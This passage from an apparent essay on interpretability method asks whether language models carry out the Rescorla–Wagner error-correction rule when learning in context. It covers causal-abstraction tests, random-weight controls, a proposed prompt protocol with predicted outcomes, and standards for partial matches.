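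- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- Some activity in each layer could produce each possible answer.
- The algorithm's steps can fit into the network's layers in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers.

If a layer's activity identifies the prompt, a sufficiently complicated translation between the activity and the equation's variables can do the Rescorla–Wagner arithmetic itself, just as an elaborate decoder can do it from a list of past trials. It can also select whichever edit to the activity produces the answer the equation requires. If such translations were allowed, a softmax network that only averages would count as implementing the Rescorla–Wagner equation, as long as it gave the same answers.

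Sutter and colleagues also trained such translations, using a task in which the model completes a sentence with a name. If Juana and Kristi find something and Kristi gives it to someone, for example, the next word should be "Juana". Flexible non-linear translations reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on Pythia language models with random weights, which can't do this task.

Linear translations were less permissive. As a Pythia model with 410 million parameters learned the task, the linear translation's score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. The flexible translations also failed on sentences with names they hadn't been fitted on.

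Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the proof. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm whenever some translation works, but they think such a translation explains little unless it helps predict what the network will do in new cases. For example, they cite Huang and colleagues, who used linear translations to find variables in language models. Those variables helped predict whether a model would perform well on altered versions of a task.

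This reply seems right, so the translation should be linear and use only a few dimensions, and the researcher should test it on foods or invented words that were not used to fit it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes a standard way to find such a translation, distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to look for a small set of directions that respond to swaps as the algorithm predicts. Requiring linearity could still miss something, since small recurrent networks can store sequences in a non-linear code. But Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no pretrained large language model that stored a causal variable in non-linear form.

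### Networks that should fail the test

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A then-standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, and so found places in the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results from neural networks. In its own example, a probe distinguished favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones with some success, using the activity of a randomly weighted version of BERT, an early language model.

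The paper recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights and seeing how much of the result remains. What remains can come from the words of the prompt alone. A researcher can also randomise only a block of layers, to test whether the result depends on what those layers learned, or use a copy of the network saved early in training.

For the Rescorla–Wagner claim, a random network is a weak control because it can't learn much from its prompt. Small trained networks with known rules would be stronger controls. Qiao proves that blocking is exactly zero in a layer that stores co-occurrences, even if its memory fades. If a search finds a working $\Sigma V$ in that layer as easily as in DeltaNet, the $\Sigma V$ probably comes from the translation rather than from the network.

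### A protocol for the mixed prompts

This test requires changes to Wang and colleagues' prompts, which have no outcome and never present two sources together as competing cues. Averaging over positions also removed any effect of order.

A new version could ask who founded an invented town. Good passages name one founder and bad passages name another. Each passage opens with an invented source and ends with the founder's name, so the source and the topic are cues and the name is the outcome. The researcher measures the probability of the bad name before the model writes anything. To begin with, every passage has a new source, so that only the topic carries over from one passage to the next. Three hypotheses then make definite predictions:

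- **Error correction.** The topic's strength starts at zero. Each bad passage moves it 20% of the way to 1, and each good passage moves it 20% of the way to 0.
- **Weighted average.** A bad passage counts five times as much as a good one, wherever it is.
- **Bayesian updating.** Each passage is independent evidence about the founder. A bad passage adds 0.5 to the log odds of the bad name, and a good passage subtracts 0.1.

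| Prompt | Error correction | Weighted average | Bayesian updating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One bad passage, last of twenty | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| One bad passage, first of twenty | 0.003 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| A hundred passages, every twentieth bad | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.001 |

Rotating the passages would average the value over all twenty positions, which gives 0.05 under error correction and hides the difference between 0.003 and 0.20. The hundred passages all need different sources and wording, because a sensible Bayesian wouldn't count copies as independent evidence.

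A large effect of order would count against the simple average and the simple Bayesian model, but it wouldn't show that the network uses error correction. Like the Bayesian estimator that stored every outcome, a network could get exactly the same numbers as error correction from a weighted average that favours recent text. So the researcher also has to test for a shared error.

The test requires compound passages, in which two sources jointly name the founder. Source A gives the bad name in eight passages, and then A and B jointly give it in eight more. The last question asks which founder B alone would name. In the control prompt, another source replaces A in the eight solo passages. Further sources should give the good name often enough that the topic favours neither founder.

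If we leave the topic out of the sum and put A's solo passages before the joint ones, error correction at the same 20% rate gives B a strength of 0.08, compared with 0.49 in the control. If A's solo passages come after the joint ones, B ends at 0.49 in both prompts. As in the log-file experiment, A's solo passages should not change an average over the passages that mention B, whichever order they come in, while a Bayesian who works out what each source contributes should find B weak in both orders.

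The swap needs only one joint passage, placed last. If A's eight solo passages come before it, the prediction of the bad name is 0.83, so B gains only 0.03. In the control prompt, neither A nor B predicts anything yet, so B gains 0.20.

 

The first swap should copy all the activity on the joint passage, in every layer, from the prompt with A's solo passages into the control prompt. The search for the right direction should come later. Copying all the activity needs no translation, so the objection of Sutter and colleagues doesn't apply. If the network sets B's strength when it reads the joint passage, B should fall from 0.20 to 0.03. If B doesn't change, the network must be comparing A with B later, when it reaches the question, and the equation doesn't describe its steps.

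If B falls, the researcher can look for the prediction itself. It should be present at the token just before the founder's name, in a fairly early or middle layer, because only a later layer can compare it with the name at the next token. The researcher fits a linear translation on one set of source names, then swaps only that activity on prompts with new names. B should again fall to 0.03. In the Gated DeltaNet layers of a hybrid such as Qwen3-Next, the researcher doesn't need to search, because each layer reads a prediction out of its memory and the researcher can overwrite that prediction directly.

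An averaging network doesn't use the prediction, so this narrower swap should not change B's strength. It should also have no effect on a Bayesian network that weighs all the passages together at the end. A Bayesian network that updates after every passage might well compute an error, and then the swap would change B's strength. But in that network B would still lose strength when the passages with A alone came last, which never happens under the Rescorla–Wagner equation.

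| Hypothesis | Results that would refute it |
| --- | --- |
| Error correction | B is equally weak in both orders, or copying all the activity on the joint passage leaves B unchanged |
| Weighted average | A's solo passages weaken B in either order |
| Bayesian updating | The hundred-passage prompt still gives about 0.20, or B is weak only when A's solo passages come first |

All three could fail. For example, a model might show no blocking but give far more weight to recent passages, which would suggest an average that depends on position.

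### How much agreement is enough

No trained language model will match the equation exactly, so researchers need a standard for partial matches. In Geiger and colleagues' general method, the researcher chooses a measure of the discrepancy between the two models' results, how often to sample each kind of edit, and a statistic to summarise the discrepancies. The simple model is an approximate abstraction if the resulting score passes a cutoff, which they leave open. They note that Beckers and colleagues had earlier proposed using the largest discrepancy instead of an average. For example, if the network is off by 0.02 in nineteen swaps and by 0.40 in the twentieth, the average discrepancy is about 0.04, a tenth of the largest.

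*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also sets a cutoff for how much the simple model's outputs can differ from those of the part of the network it describes. It notes that any such part is a perfect interpretation of itself, which is true but unhelpful. The test therefore has to require that the model be simple as well as close.

Researchers can also test which inputs the match holds for. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) looks for the largest set of inputs within which every swap gives the predicted result. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) divides the inputs among several simple models, each of which must reach a minimum accuracy on its share, and reports how many inputs are left without a useful model. This could suit a language model that corrects errors in short prompts and looks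 up old lines in long ones. But the researcher should fix the cutoff between short and long in advance, say at fifty lines, because otherwise the equation will be matched with whichever prompts happen to fit it.

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests whether the things a hypothesis leaves out affect a network's behaviour. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes it as replacing activity in ways that should preserve the behaviour if the hypothesis is right. Under the Rescorla–Wagner equation, eight lines in which the patient eats shrimp and stays well leave the strength of shrimp at zero, the same as without those lines. Swapping the activity for shrimp between a prompt with the lines and one without them should therefore make no difference to later learning. A network that counted lines would probably fail this test. A rat would fail it too,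 because repeated exposure to a stimulus without consequences slows later learning about it, an effect called latent inhibition.

Geiger, Harding and Icard add that a simple model with some errors can explain more than a complicated one with none. If a network usually follows the equation, its exceptions may be cases in which it misrepresents a cue's strength. This is reasonable as long as the simple model keeps predicting new cases, since otherwise anyone could call any mismatch the network's mistake.

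None of these proposals gives a passing score that would suit every case, and probably none exists. A score of 90% is weak evidence for the rule if a weighted average scores 88% on the same swaps. A better standard is that the equation, with one simple translation fixed before the test, predicts the results of new swaps much better than its rivals do on prompts where their predictions differ widely. The claim should also be limited to the kinds of prompts that support it. A language model that passed with eight solo passages and eight joint ones, but not with a hundred of each, would compute the rule only for short prompts.
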